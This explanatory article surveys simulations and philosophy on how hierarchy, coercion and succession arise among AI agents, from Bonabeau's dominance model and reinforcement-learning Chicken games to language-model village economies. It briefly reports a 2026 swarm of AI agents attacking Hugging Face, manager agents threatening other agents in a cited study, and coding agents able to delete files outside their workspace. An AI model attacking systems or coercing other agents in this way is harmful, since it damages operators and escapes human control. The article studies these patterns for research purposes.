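# Minimal conditions for hierarchy and coercion among AI agents

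## What the four conditions and the three outcomes mean

An artificial agent is a computer program that observes its surroundings and chooses its own actions. Researchers have seen groups of interacting agents settle into patterns also found among animals and people, often without anyone designing them to. Some agents lead and others follow, a new agent takes over a leading role, or one agent pressures another into acting a certain way.

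People have long asked which conditions are enough to produce hierarchy and coercion among animals and humans. The question became pressing for software in July 2026, when a swarm of AI agents attacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face. The four main candidates are a shared goal, unequal resources, a means of communication, and the absence of any outside authority over the group. The answer depends heavily on definitions, because an experimenter who counts every talkative agent as a leader and every firm request as coercion will find both in almost any group.

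### Three kinds of agent

Rule-based agents follow instructions that a programmer wrote out in full. They usually appear in an agent-based model, a simulation in which a researcher watches what many such agents do as a group. In *Agent-Based Computational Models And Generative Social Science*, Epstein (1999) describes the typical design, in which the agents differ from one another, deal mostly with their neighbours, have little information, and start without a central controller. For example, in *From Cooperation to Hierarchy*, Mao and Tino (2026) simulated a population whose members forage in groups of three, reproduce, and pass their ability on to their offspring.

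Reinforcement-learning agents are programs that start without a strategy. They try actions, receive a numerical reward, and adjust themselves to collect more of it. In *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024) trained groups of six such agents on a game of conflict. They wrote the table of rewards but no rule about who should yield to whom.

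Language-model agents run on a model trained on vast amounts of human text, and they receive their role and task in a written prompt. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies*, ran 18 such agents through 30 rounds of a simulated village economy. The training text includes many descriptions of committees, armies and families, so a hierarchy among such agents may come as much from that text as from the conditions of the experiment.

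### Hierarchy

A hierarchy is a lasting asymmetry in which some agents regularly defer to others or take direction from them. Mao and Tino measure it from a record of who follows whom. On each foraging trip one agent acts as "speaker", a temporary coordinator, and the others listen. The researchers count how often agent *i* has listened to agent *j* (call this $w_{ij}$), give every agent a level $h$, and compute a quantity called trophic incoherence, which ecologists devised for food webs:

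$$F = \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,(h_j - h_i - 1)^2}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}}$$

If every agent listens only to agents exactly one level above it, $F$ is 0. If two agents listen to each other equally often, they are on the same level and $F$ is 1. A low value indicates a hierarchy if it persists for generations, but very little if it appears on a single trip.

Duration is hard to achieve with language-model agents because they are expensive to run. The sessions in *Emergence, Asymmetry, and Value in AI Networks* (2026) had between nine and twenty-five agents and lasted about an hour. The researchers concede that this was too short to tell whether the same agents keep leading as the theme changes or others take over.

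An asymmetry of this sort can rest on dominance, agreed authority or assignment. Dominance is established through contests, and an agent that yields in them does not necessarily follow the other's lead. Rachum and colleagues use the game of Chicken, in which each of two players chooses "hawk" or "dove". In their version, a hawk that meets a dove gets 5 and the dove gets −2, two doves get 0 each, and two hawks get −10 each. An agent's aggressiveness toward a given opponent is the share of their meetings in which it plays hawk, and one agent dominates another when its aggressiveness is higher by more than 0.55. For example, an agent that plays hawk in 90% of its meetings with an opponent dominates that opponent if the opponent plays hawk in only 10% of them.

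Agreed authority can be seen in whose proposals the other agents adopt. In the village economy of Ji and colleagues, the agents discuss the division of labour for two rounds, and then each decides for itself how to work, with no vote and no penalty. The researchers then measure each agent's authority by how often its proposals were adopted. An agent can raise this count by making more proposals, and Ji and colleagues found that the intensity of an agent's proposals strongly predicted its authority. It would be useful to also measure the share of each agent's proposals that others adopt.

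Assignment means that somebody outside the group hands out the role, for instance by writing "you are the manager" into a prompt. An assigned hierarchy is not evidence that hierarchies emerge, and the assigned role may carry no real power. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to check, which is to pick an outcome and identify which groups of participants can bring it about. A group is a *minimal sufficient coalition* if it can produce the outcome but could not do so if any one member were removed. In the paper's example, a bank owes a client compensation. If the case handler has no access to payments, no coalition can pay the client. If the handler can pay directly, the handler alone is a minimal sufficient coalition. If the handler can only request a payment and a reviewer can only approve it, the only such coalition is the two of them together.

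Chen and colleagues applied this test to 13 configurations of three coding agents, using a list of 599 outcomes such as deleting a file outside the workspace. The configurations' names were poor guides to what the agents could do. OpenCode's "Plan" configuration blocks ordinary file editing, but it could reach the same 537 outcomes as the "Build" configuration because it still had access to the command line. In Codex, moving up to "Full Access" increased the number of outcomes the system could reach only from 597 to 599, but the share that the assistant could bring about alone rose from 53% to 100%.

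The test also distinguishes two ways of adding an agent to a system. A new agent that can do alone what an existing agent already could doesn't change the existing agent's position, but one whose approval is required gains a veto it can use to bargain or threaten. The test measures capacity, however, and an agent can hold every permission in a group whose members ignore it, so a finding of hierarchy also requires a record of behaviour.

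### Coercion

Coercion is getting an agent to act by threatening to make it worse off if it refuses. The modern debate about coercion goes back to Robert Nozick's 1969 essay. In the simplified version of his account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, P coerces Q when P aims to keep Q from some action and communicates that it will respond to the action in a way that makes acting less desirable to Q than refraining. Q must also find this claim credible and refrain, partly to make the consequence less likely.

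Force is different from coercion on this account, though Kiener's *Coercion* calls it physical coercion and distinguishes it from volitional coercion, which works through the target's choice. For example, an agent uses force if it shuts down a rival's process, but makes a threat if it says it will do so unless the rival hands over its data. Coercion also differs from manipulation. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) follows a definition of coercion in which the coercer leaves the target only one acceptable option and the target rationally takes it, with its capacity to decide intact.

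Nozick's last two conditions, that Q complies and does so because of the threat, are hard to apply in practice. If Q ignores the threat, there is only attempted coercion. Most theorists accept this, according to Kiener, though others call the technique coercion whether or not it works. A transcript alone cannot establish that Q complied because of the threat, but a researcher can rerun the same situation without the threat and see whether compliance falls. Without such a comparison, an experiment that records threats by manager agents, like *Coercion and deception in AI to AI management*, provides evidence only of attempted coercion.

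The hardest part of the definition is "worse off", because it needs a point of comparison, which philosophers call the baseline. If you keep your money, a robber will hurt you and a travel agent will not give you a holiday. The robber is making a threat because people who keep their money are normally unharmed. The travel agent is making an offer because people who keep their money normally don't get a free holiday. Nozick saw that "normally" is ambiguous. Suppose a slave owner beats a slave every day, and one day proposes to skip the beating if the slave does a certain task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens (the statistical baseline), but a threat compared with what ought to happen (the moral baseline).

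Nozick proposed using whichever of the two baselines the target prefers. Alan Wertheimer, in his 1987 book *Coercion*, used the moral baseline. On his account, a proposal is a threat if refusal would leave the target worse off than it ought to be, and the threat coerces only if the target also has no reasonable alternative to giving in. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, he accepted that several baselines are useful and that the choice depends on what is at issue.

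Neither baseline works well for software. The moral baseline is hard to apply because nobody has settled what one program owes another. The statistical baseline fails where coercion is most entrenched. If a strong agent raids a weak one every round, then proposes to stop in return for half of the weak one's food, the raids are the normal course of events, so the demand for tribute counts as a generous offer. David Zimmerman's suggestion, which he made about job offers, works better. It is to compare the proposal with what the target would have without the proposer's special interference. According to *Coercive Wage Offers*, non-moral accounts like his are attractive because they let one identify coercion without first answering contentious moral questions. A workable baseline for agents is therefore what the target would have if the other agent left it alone and kept any agreement already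 on record between them. "Worse off" can then mean less food, a lower reward, deleted files, a smaller budget or a shutdown, and the agent need not feel anything.

Three cases show where the line falls.

- One agent tells another, "Give me your results or I will delete your files." Left alone, the second agent would keep its files, so this is a threat. If the second agent gives up the results in order to save the files, the first has coerced it.
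- One agent tells another, "You promised to check my code, so please keep your word." The speaker attaches no consequence to a refusal, and Nozick's third condition fails. The plea may work very well, but it works as persuasion. Kiener notes that some scholars do count strong moral or social pressure as coercive, for example on people whose relatives need a kidney, so the exclusion is a choice. Had the speaker added "or I will have your budget cut", the plea would have become a threat.
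- One agent refuses to share its notes unless another takes over some of its work, and it never owed anyone the notes. Left alone, the second agent would not have them, so the first is only bargaining. Zimmerman's qualification applies if the first agent has also blocked every other source of the same information.

The third case is the most disputed. Joan McGregor holds that superior bargaining power can itself be coercive if the weaker party depends on the stronger and the stronger can decide whether the weaker suffers serious harm. Her view is reasonable for labour markets, but in a study of unequal resources it would make inequality lead to coercion largely by definition, so it seems better to record hard bargaining separately.

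Dominance without any message is another borderline case. The agent that yields in Chicken may have been through damaging clashes, but it has received no stated threat. Scott Anderson's account, which is based on an agent's power to enforce its decisions and does not require a specific demand, would count some such cases as coercion. On the narrower definition, they are dominance until one agent makes its conduct conditional on what another does and the other can tell. The narrower definition applies whether or not the coercion is justified, so a police officer who shouts "drop the gun or I will shoot" also coerces.

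### Succession

Succession occurs when a leading role passes to a new holder, so that the role outlasts the agent that held it. Chen and colleagues distinguish a class of participants with the same powers from the particular instance that exercises those powers at a given moment. In these terms, a succession replaces the instance and keeps the class.

Two other patterns can look like succession in a log. One is rotation, as in Mao and Tino's model, where the speaker may change from one trip to the next and there is no standing office to inherit. The other is a fresh start, in which the leader disappears, the group goes back to having no leader, and a second agent later earns a following from nothing. A researcher can tell succession from a fresh start by removing the leader and timing how long the others take to defer to a replacement. If they defer much sooner than they did to the original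 leader, and on the same matters, something about the role has survived. Because an operator can restart a software agent with its memory intact, it is sensible to treat a restarted agent as a new holder of the role only when its memory does not carry over.

### The four conditions

Agents share a goal when the same result counts as success for all of them. They can have the same *kind* of goal without sharing one. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of traders who each want to maximise their own profit and compete with one another. A planner, an executor and a reviewer that write one program together do share a goal. An experimenter can vary this condition by rewarding agents for the group's result, their own, or a mixture of the two.

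Resources are unequal when some agents have more of something useful, such as strength, food, information or permissions. Mao and Tino draw each agent's starting ability from a bell curve around 100 and vary the inequality by widening or narrowing the curve. It matters whether the inequality was there at the start, because inequality that grows during the run may be a result of the hierarchy. The kind of resource matters as well as the amount. Ji and colleagues compare villages in which everybody has balanced skills with villages in which each group specialises in one product. Specialists need each other in a way that agents differing only in strength do not.

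Communication ranges from none to private channels. The agents in Rachum and colleagues' study exchange no messages and see only their opponent's identity, which is enough for them to treat different opponents differently. The agents in Ji and colleagues' study make public speeches. Communication also includes what the platform displays. In *Emergence, Asymmetry, and Value in AI Networks*, the agents could see follower relations, scores and a ranking, and the researchers say these displays may have produced the hierarchy they observed. They suggest a run without visible scores as the natural next test.

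The last condition is the absence of an external authority, a party outside the group that can make and enforce rules for its members. In Thomas Hobbes's classic argument for why this matters, whoever performs first in a bargain can't be sure the other side will follow unless some power can compel it to. Agents with no external authority may have to do without binding promises or find an enforcer among themselves.

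For software, the absence of external authority is always a matter of degree, because somebody wrote the prompts, set the budgets and can switch the machines off. Ji and colleagues impose no vote, no central authority and no procedure for settling conflicts, yet their program pools each community's goods and hands them out by a fixed formula, which amounts to a tax that no villager can evade. External authority is weakest when an operator sets up the world and then stays out of it. It is stronger when the operator watches and could intervene, and strongest when a person or a program punishes breaches while the agents run. "No external authority" can reasonably mean that nobody outside the group settles disputes among the agents or punishes them during the run, provided the researcher also states what the operator fixed beforehand. On open platforms, it can be impossible to establish whether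 even this condition holds. Lee and colleagues point out that the public record of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, does not show how far human users steer what the agents post.

Another claim by Lee and colleagues seems to conflict with this. They list shared rules and governance among four properties that a population of agents must have to be a valid society. They say that agents that meet across the open internet, with no common protocol and no way to resolve disputes, do not form one. Much of this disagreement is about words. Their "rules" include which actions are possible and who can see what, and every simulation has rules of that sort. A hierarchy also needs far less than a society does, and can exist among three agents. Their view is still a warning for experimenters, because if leaders appear only on platforms that rank their users, the platforms' designers helped cause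 them to appear.

### Sufficient, necessary and minimal

A set of conditions is *sufficient* for an outcome if the outcome occurs whenever all of them hold. A condition is *necessary* if the outcome never occurs without it. A sufficient set is *minimal* if removing any one condition makes it insufficient. The results in this table are invented.

| Run | Shared goal | Unequal resources | Communication | No outside authority | Does a leader emerge? |
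|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 3 | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| 5 | yes | no | no | no | no |
| 6 | no | no | yes | no | no |
| 7 | no | yes | no | yes | yes |

In run 1, all four conditions hold and a leader emerges. Runs 2 to 4 show that a shared goal and communication are sufficient for this, whatever the resources and authority are like. Runs 5 and 6 show that neither is enough alone, so the pair is a minimal sufficient set. But neither is necessary, because a leader emerges in run 7 without either. Perhaps the strongest agent in that run subdued the rest.

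In practice, the same set-up can end differently each time it runs, so "sufficient" has to mean "in nearly all runs". The number of runs therefore matters. Rachum and colleagues trained 300 populations, while Ji and colleagues, whose agents cost more to run, used five random starts per condition. Mathematical models avoid this problem, but their claims are narrower. *On Leadership Emergence in Opinion Dynamics on Social Networks* (2026) derives conditions under which an agent's leadership can only grow, but only for agents with one parameter above 1, where the mathematics stays tractable. What happens to the other agents remains an open question.

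Any such result also depends on the parts of the model that were held fixed. Mao and Tino report preliminary checks in which the hierarchy did not last if they switched off either the initial differences in ability or the random variation between generations, so both are necessary in their model. But the model also has rules that make abler agents more likely to become speaker and let ability affect reproductive success, and any list of minimal conditions has to include those rules.

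The usual justification for this style of research comes from Epstein, whose motto is "If you didn't grow it, you didn't explain its emergence." On this view, explaining a social pattern requires specifying agents and local rules that produce it from a state in which it does not yet exist. Proving that the pattern would be stable once established is not enough. Likewise, an experiment that starts with an appointed leader can show that leadership persists, but not how it arises.

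A simulation that fails to reproduce a pattern is also informative. Epstein and his colleagues simulated the Anasazi of one Arizona valley between 800 and 1300 AD, using only environmental rules. The simulated population collapsed around 1300, as the real one did, but some households stayed in the simulated valley while everyone left the real one. The environmental rules were therefore not sufficient to reproduce the full abandonment. One interpretation is that institutions or culture also played a part.

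Generating a pattern from one set of agent rules shows one way it can arise and leaves other ways unexplored, as Epstein concedes. The rules are only a candidate explanation, and may be a poor one. For example, a well-known mathematical procedure draws a convincing fern by placing the tip first, then a few branches, then a piece of root, which is not how ferns grow. When two sets of rules produce the same pattern, Epstein wants to decide between them using evidence about the individual agents, from a psychology laboratory if necessary. *Inverse Generative Social Science* (2023) describes a systematic way to look for rival explanations, in which the researcher starts from the pattern and uses a program to evolve agent rules that generate it.

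The objection is partly easier to answer for artificial agents, because a researcher can read a rule-based agent's rules. That advantage largely disappears with language-model agents, whose "rules" include billions of trained numbers that nobody can read as a list of assumptions. A researcher can remove a line from the prompt, but not easily what the model learned about bosses. Repeating the experiment on models from other developers, as Ji and colleagues did with two, helps a little, although those models learned from much the same human writing.

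## How repeated contests rank agents that start out equal

A ranking can arise among agents that start out identical and have no shared goal or language. It only requires that pairs of them compete repeatedly for something that one can have and the other can't, and that each result influences the next.

Biologists first noticed this influence in animals. An animal that has won an earlier contest is more likely to win later ones (the *winner effect*), and one that has lost is more likely to lose again (the *loser effect*). Researchers have reported these effects in species including chickens, crickets, fish, mice and wasps. The effects help explain pecking orders. According to *Statistical physics of social dynamics* (2007), Landau pointed out in 1951 that the animals' own traits, such as strength, could not account for the observed hierarchies. Later observations support him. When the same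 hens formed a hierarchy twice, with a period of isolation in between, their ranks on the two occasions were only weakly related.

### Bonabeau's model

Bonabeau, Theraulaz and Deneubourg (1995), in *Phase diagram of a model of self-organizing hierarchies*, built these effects into a simple simulation. Each agent has a single number, its strength $F$, which starts at 0 for everybody. The agents wander over a grid of squares, and the same things happen at every time step:

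1. Each agent moves to a random neighbouring square.
2. If another agent already occupies the square, the two fight over it.
3. The winner's strength rises by 1 and the loser's falls by 1.
4. All strengths drift back toward 0, so old results gradually stop counting.

Agent $i$ defeats agent $j$ with probability

$$Q_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\eta (F_i - F_j)}}$$

The parameter $\eta$ sets how much strength affects who wins. At $\eta = 0$ every fight is a coin toss, and at very high values the stronger agent always wins. To make strengths drift back to 0, *Mathematical Model of Self-Organizing Hierarchies in Animal Societies* (Bonabeau, Theraulaz and Deneubourg, 1996) replaces each strength $F$ with $F - \mu \tanh F$ at each step. Since $\tanh F$ is close to $F$ for small values and never exceeds 1, a small strength shrinks by roughly the fraction $\mu$ and a large one by roughly the fixed amount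 $\mu$.

Take $\eta = 1$ and $\mu = 0.1$, and two agents, A and B, that have never fought. Each has a 50% chance of winning. Suppose A wins. The strengths are now 1 and −1, and one step of forgetting reduces them to 0.92 and −0.92. If the two meet again straight away, A's chance of winning is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-1.85}} \approx 0.86$$

If A also wins the second fight, its chance of winning a third is 97%, even though its first win was luck. If B wins the second fight instead, the two are almost even again.

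Now suppose that A and B don't meet for twenty steps after their first fight. Their strengths shrink to about 0.15 and −0.15, and A's chance in the second fight is only 57%. So a hierarchy needs meetings that are frequent relative to forgetting, and it is possible to work out how frequent. Imagine a large population in which everybody has strength 0 except one agent with a small advantage $x$. This agent wins slightly more than half of its fights and gains about $\eta x/2$ in strength per fight on average. If it fights in a fraction $\rho$ of all steps, it gains $\rho\eta x/2$ per step, while forgetting takes away $\mu x$. The advantage therefore grows only if

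$$\rho > \frac{2\mu}{\eta}$$

With the numbers above, the threshold is 0.2, so agents must fight in more than one step out of five. Small disadvantages grow under the same condition. On the grid, crowding determines how often agents meet. Bonabeau and colleagues simulated 50,000 agents and found that each agent's chances of winning fluctuated around one half below a critical density, but quickly settled at different values well above it.

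Some animals fit this prediction. Certain crayfish and frogs normally keep to their own territories but form stable hierarchies when people force them together. The banded knife fish does the opposite, keeping territories at high density and forming a dominance order at low density. The model also implies that a group that splits up and re-forms will often end up in a different order. In an experiment with cockroaches, about half of the hierarchies re-formed in the same order, which suggests that rank depends a good deal on luck but also on lasting traits or memories.

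How often agents meet does not always determine whether a hierarchy forms. Bonabeau and colleagues found that when $\eta$ is below 2, equality and hierarchy can both be stable just below the threshold. Agents that start out equal stay equal there, while agents that start with very different histories can form a lasting hierarchy under the same rules.

Physicists have argued about whether the threshold is real. In *Phase transition in hierarchy model of Bonabeau et al*, Stauffer reports that he and a colleague traced the sharp jump to strengths that never settled down. When they changed the rule, inequality rose smoothly with density. He then recovered a sharp transition by making $\eta$ depend on how unequal the society already was. In *Bonabeau hierarchy models revisited*, Lacasa and Luque confirm a threshold in the original model, using calculations that leave out the grid and mix the agents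 at random. They also found that equality is stable at every density in Stauffer's version. Hierarchies had still appeared in his simulations, probably because a start-up setting outside the stated rules fixed the inequality figure at its maximum for the first ten steps, which let chance differences build up.

Ben-Naim and Redner also found a threshold in a simpler model, in which the stronger agent always gains a point and every agent loses points at a steady rate $r$. If $r$ is 1 or more, nobody's strength grows without limit. If $r$ is 0.3, 30% of the agents stay at the bottom and the other 70% keep climbing.

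The loser effect seems to be especially powerful. In *Asymmetry in hierarchy model of Bonabeau et al*, which uses Stauffer's version, hierarchy appears once agents fill about 32% of the grid if a defeat removes as much strength as a victory adds. That threshold falls to 13.4% if a defeat removes twice as much strength as a victory adds, and to 0.6% if it removes four times as much. Larger losses from defeat also concentrate success. When Bonabeau and colleagues set the gain from a victory at 0.25 and the loss from a defeat at 1.75, one agent won practically all its contests and all the others were equally unsuccessful.

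### Landau's measure of linearity

A hierarchy is *linear* if the agents form a single line in which each dominates everyone below it. It is not linear if it contains a circle, as when A dominates B, B dominates C and C dominates A. Landau's measure expresses how close a group comes to a perfect line. If $n_i$ is the number of agents that agent $i$ dominates in a group of $N$, then

$$h = \frac{12}{N^3 - N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left(n_i - \frac{N-1}{2}\right)^2$$

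For four agents, the fraction in front of the sum is 12/60, or 0.2, and the average number of agents dominated is 1.5. In a perfect line, the agents dominate 3, 2, 1 and 0 others. The squared differences from 1.5 add up to 5, so $h = 1$. If A dominates the other three, while B dominates C, C dominates D and D dominates B, the numbers are 3, 1, 1 and 1. The squared differences then add up to 3, so $h = 0.6$.

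That 0.6 is exactly what coin tosses would produce on average in groups of four, because the expected value for random results is $3/(N+1)$. By luck alone, three in eight groups of four would form a perfect line, compared with only about 2% of groups of six, so larger groups provide much better evidence.

Bonabeau's model makes a linear hierarchy almost inevitable because a single number determines how an agent fares against everybody. This rules out cycles in which A ranks above B, B above C, and C above A. Bonabeau and colleagues tried letting the agents recognise one another, so that A's record against B could count separately from its general record. This changed nothing unless the agents recognised nearly everybody and the pair's own history made up more than about 40% of the strength used in their contests. Beyond that point cycles appeared, and when only the pair's own history counted,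 the outcome was essentially random.

### What space changes

In Bonabeau's simulation, the grid mainly controls how often agents meet. Space plays a larger part in DomWorld, a simulation of primate groups that Charlotte Hemelrijk described in 2000. As Rachum and colleagues explain, its agents follow a fixed flowchart to decide whether to attack an opponent or flee, rather than maximising a reward. The resulting hierarchies have properties similar to those in real animal societies. Attacking and fleeing also move the agents, so each fight can change who is near whom and therefore who fights next. A loser that gets away may avoid further defeats.

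Spatial layout can determine whether ranks form at all. In 1983 Hogeweg and Hesper simulated a bumblebee nest in which weaker bees had a fair chance of beating stronger ones. Lasting ranks appeared only if the nest had two separate regions. Bonabeau and colleagues attributed this to the amount of luck in the fights. In their own model the stronger agent nearly always wins, so early differences persist without separate regions.

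A ranking can form even when agents have no positions in space. In *Bonabeau model on a fully connected graph*, Malarz, Stauffer and Kułakowski removed the grid and let any agent meet any other. They used Stauffer's idea that strength matters more in a more unequal group. Hierarchies still formed when forgetting was weak. Adding agents without adding fights made hierarchy harder to sustain, because each agent fought less often between rounds of forgetting. Above 175 agents, the outcome also depended on how unequal the agents were at the start.

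### Agents that learn to yield

The agents in these simulations make few real decisions, and in Bonabeau's model the programmers wrote the winner effect into the rules. Rachum and colleagues left it out to see whether reinforcement learning would produce a hierarchy without it.

The Chicken Coop environment divides six agents into three random pairs for each episode, and each pair plays one round of Chicken. Each agent sees only its opponent's ID number. Each agent also has its own neural network, which PPO, a standard learning algorithm, updates after every 512 episodes.

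The game's rewards push any two agents toward opposite roles. If an opponent plays hawk with probability $p$, playing hawk against it earns $5 - 15p$ on average (5 against a dove, −10 against another hawk) and playing dove earns $-2p$. Dove becomes the better choice once $p$ exceeds 5/13, or about 38%. If A plays hawk against B slightly more often than that, B does better by playing dove, and the more B plays dove, the more A earns by playing hawk. Learning from these rewards thus provides the same kind of feedback that Bonabeau and colleagues had to program in.

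The 300 populations settled into 248 different hierarchies, and no hierarchy appeared in more than three of them. Which agent came out on top looks like pure luck. Six agents can be ranked in 720 ways, and 300 random rankings would include about 245 different ones on average.

The orderliness of the hierarchies is far more surprising. Only 17 of the 248 contained a circle, so about 93% were perfectly linear, compared with the 2% expected from coin tosses. Yet the agents had only their opponent's identity to go on, which led to random results in Bonabeau's extended model. The most likely explanation is that each agent uses one network for all its opponents, so what it learns by yielding to one may carry over to the others, much like a loser effect.

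The agents also enforced the hierarchy. When a subordinate plays hawk against its superior, both usually get −10. Every agent except the lowest imposes this penalty on those below it, which Rachum and colleagues describe as punishment. But the superior plays hawk whether or not the subordinate rebels, so this is still dominance without coercion, and it is not enough to produce tribute backed by threats.

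To check whether recognition mattered, Rachum and colleagues replaced the opponent's number with a random one in 0% to 100% of cases, in steps of 10 points, and trained ten populations at each level. As the share of random numbers rose, the two agents in a pair differed less in aggressiveness, so the tendency to form a hierarchy weakened.

In the last experiment, the researchers trained ten populations until each had a hierarchy. They then moved a few experienced agents into a new group, where untrained agents took over the remaining identification numbers. With two experienced agents and four newcomers, a median of 80% of the relationships among the newcomers had the same direction as those between the previous holders of their numbers, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

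The experienced agents had learned only their own relationships, but they could still pass on the old order because they treat the numbers differently. A newcomer with a low-ranking agent's number meets two hawks and learns to yield, while one with a high-ranking number meets two doves. If these lessons carry over, two newcomers will end up in the old order whenever an experienced agent ranks between them. This is true of half of all pairs. If luck decides the rest, 75% of the relationships should match the old order, which is close to the observed figure. The newcomers' ranks therefore came from their numbers and had nothing to do with ability.

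These results come from a single learning algorithm, and the ranks were stable only when the agents learned slowly. In preliminary runs with faster learning, agents held a rank for a while and then changed ranks. Rachum and colleagues also compared groups of twelve agents with groups of twelve mice and found that the top and bottom ranks were the clearest in both. However, they chose the learning rate that made the two look most alike, which weakens the resemblance as evidence. SocDom, which Leimar published in 2021, provides better support because it produced similar hierarchies with a different learning method, although Leimar designed it to imitate animals and also let the agents evolve.

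### Mao and Tino's search for minimal conditions

Mao and Tino looked for minimal conditions directly, in a model whose agents forage together instead of fighting. An agent whose energy falls below 10 looks for food with two idle neighbours. An agent with more energy than that heads for one of five villages to reproduce. Agents can die when they run out of energy or get old, and births slow as the population approaches the most the environment can support.

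An agent with ability $\alpha_i$ becomes the speaker on a foraging trip with probability

$$P_i = \frac{e^{\beta\alpha_i}}{\sum_j e^{\beta\alpha_j}}$$

This rule is very sensitive to small differences in ability. With $\beta = 1$ and abilities of 101, 100 and 99, the three agents become speaker 67%, 24% and 9% of the time. If their chances were proportional to ability, each would get the role about a third of the time. The formula for sharing food also favours abler agents, but it gives the ablest 33.7% and the least able 33.0%. Unequal food is therefore unlikely to drive the hierarchy when abilities are this close.

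A child's ability is 90% of the stronger parent's plus 10% of the parents' average, so parents with abilities of 102 and 98 have a child with 101.8. A random mutation is sometimes added. The parameter $u$ sets its typical size, and $c$ sets how much the first generation varies.

Mao and Tino then calculate trophic incoherence, which is lower when the hierarchy is clearer. For example, if one agent in a pair listens to the other nine times out of ten and the other listens once, the pair's incoherence is 0.36. They count a hierarchy as stable if the median incoherence over 20 runs is below 0.45 and the middle half of the runs lie within 0.05 of each other. For a single pair, a value of 0.45 means the same agent listens about 87% of the time.

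Over 30,000 steps, the mutation size $u$ affected whether a hierarchy formed far more than the initial variation $c$ did. With $u$ at 0.1 or less, incoherence stayed above 0.9 for every value of $c$. With $u$ at 0.5, only some runs became hierarchical. With $u$ at 1 and 2, the runs consistently ended in a stable hierarchy, even when the first generation was almost uniform ($c = 0.05$). More initial variation delayed the ordering but did not prevent it.

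The inheritance rule probably explains this. Children end up close to their stronger parent, so the original differences shrink over the generations unless mutation creates new ones. But mutation should soon create differences in a uniform population too, so it is hard to understand why the hierarchy failed in the preliminary checks without initial variation.

The critical mutation size probably reflects the speaker rule as much as hierarchy in general. The rule depends only on $\beta$ multiplied by the difference in ability, so with a higher $\beta$, smaller mutations should have the same effect. The model also has no winner effect in Bonabeau's sense, because ability is fixed for life and speaking often does not raise it. Mao and Tino's hierarchy therefore depends on a constant supply of new inequality, whereas in Bonabeau's model inequality can develop among agents that start out equal.

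### What the modellers built in

| | Bonabeau's model | Chicken Coop | Mao and Tino's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What carries the past forward | A strength score that fades | The weights of each agent's network | Inherited ability |
| Do agents need to recognise each other? | No | Yes, for clear ranks | No, the program compares abilities |
| What magnifies small differences? | Winners gain strength and losers lose it | Yielding to a likely hawk pays | A speaker rule sensitive to small gaps |

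The models store past results differently, so they differ on whether agents need to recognize each other. In Bonabeau's model, each agent has a strength score that affects every fight, even if its opponent knows nothing about it. Chicken Coop has no such score, so an agent can only treat its opponents differently if it can tell them apart. Both models need some lasting trace of earlier results, and recognition is one way to use it.

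The hierarchy in Chicken Coop also depends on hawks losing more points when they fight each other than they would by yielding. If two hawks lost 1 point each instead of 10, hawk would be the better choice against any opponent, because even against another hawk an agent would lose fewer points than by yielding. Agents that learned well would then all play hawk, and no ranking would form.

Agents in Chicken Coop cannot refuse a match, and agents in Bonabeau's model cannot walk around an opponent. *Statistical physics of social dynamics* describes two variants that give agents some choice over whom they fight. In the first, timid agents move to an empty square if they can, and otherwise fight their weakest neighbour. As density rises, a middle class of fairly successful agents appears first, and a class that wins most of its fights appears only at higher densities. In the second, agents seek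 out their strongest neighbour, and hierarchies form even at low density.

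## How a shared goal produces a leader without a contest

Contests produce rankings because one agent's gain is another's loss. Agents that all want the same result have nothing to fight over, but they can still do one job twice, leave another undone, or start two plans that don't fit together. A leader can prevent these failures, and if everybody benefits equally, it hardly matters which agent leads, as long as they all follow the same one.

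The economist Thomas Schelling studied how people manage this kind of matching in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He asked people where they would go to meet someone in New York if they had no way to arrange a place beforehand. Most chose Grand Central Station. Many other places would have worked as well, but the station stood out, and each person could expect the other to notice that. Schelling called such a choice a *focal point*.

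Another of his games comes closer to leadership. Three players each held one of the letters A, B and C. Without communicating, each wrote the three letters in some order, and they won money only if all three lists matched. The largest prize went to the player whose letter came first and the smallest to the player whose letter came last. Most players wrote ABC, including most of those who held C, since a small prize was better than none. So a familiar order can settle who comes first even when the first player gets the most.

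### A coordination game with ten agents

Suppose ten agents face ten jobs, each needing one agent. Every agent's score is the number of different jobs the group completes, and no agent can see what the others have picked. If each picks one job at random, the chance that nobody picks a given job is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%, so the group completes about 6.5 jobs on average.

Now suppose one agent stops working and gives each of the other nine a different job. The group completes 9 jobs, and every agent's score rises from 6.5 to 9, including the coordinator's, although it did none of the jobs itself.

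Having two coordinators is no better than having none. Suppose each directs four agents and picks four of the ten jobs without consulting the other. The chance that both leave out a given job is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%, so the group completes 6.4 of the ten jobs on average.

The agents therefore need to settle on a single coordinator, and any of the ten would do. If each picked a name at random, the chance of all ten picking the same one would be one in a billion. But a small difference that singles out one agent, A, can settle the choice if everyone can see it, even if it has nothing to do with ability. An agent that expects slightly more of the others to follow A than to follow anyone else does best by following A too, because agents under the same coordinator don't duplicate each other's work. If they all reason this way, they all choose A.

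Once A is the coordinator, each follower has its own reason to obey, so nobody has to punish disobedience. A follower that ignores its assignment and picks a job at random will probably duplicate someone else's work, which lowers the expected total from 9 to 8.2. In Chicken, by contrast, each agent does better if the other one yields. A leader that keeps a surplus for itself would bring back some of that conflict.

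A shared goal doesn't always need a leader. If the agents had numbered lists of themselves and of the jobs, each agent could take the job that matched its own number. All ten jobs would get done, one more than under a coordinator. A leader is useful when nobody can list the jobs in advance, or when the jobs keep changing.

### Fifty agents in Minecraft

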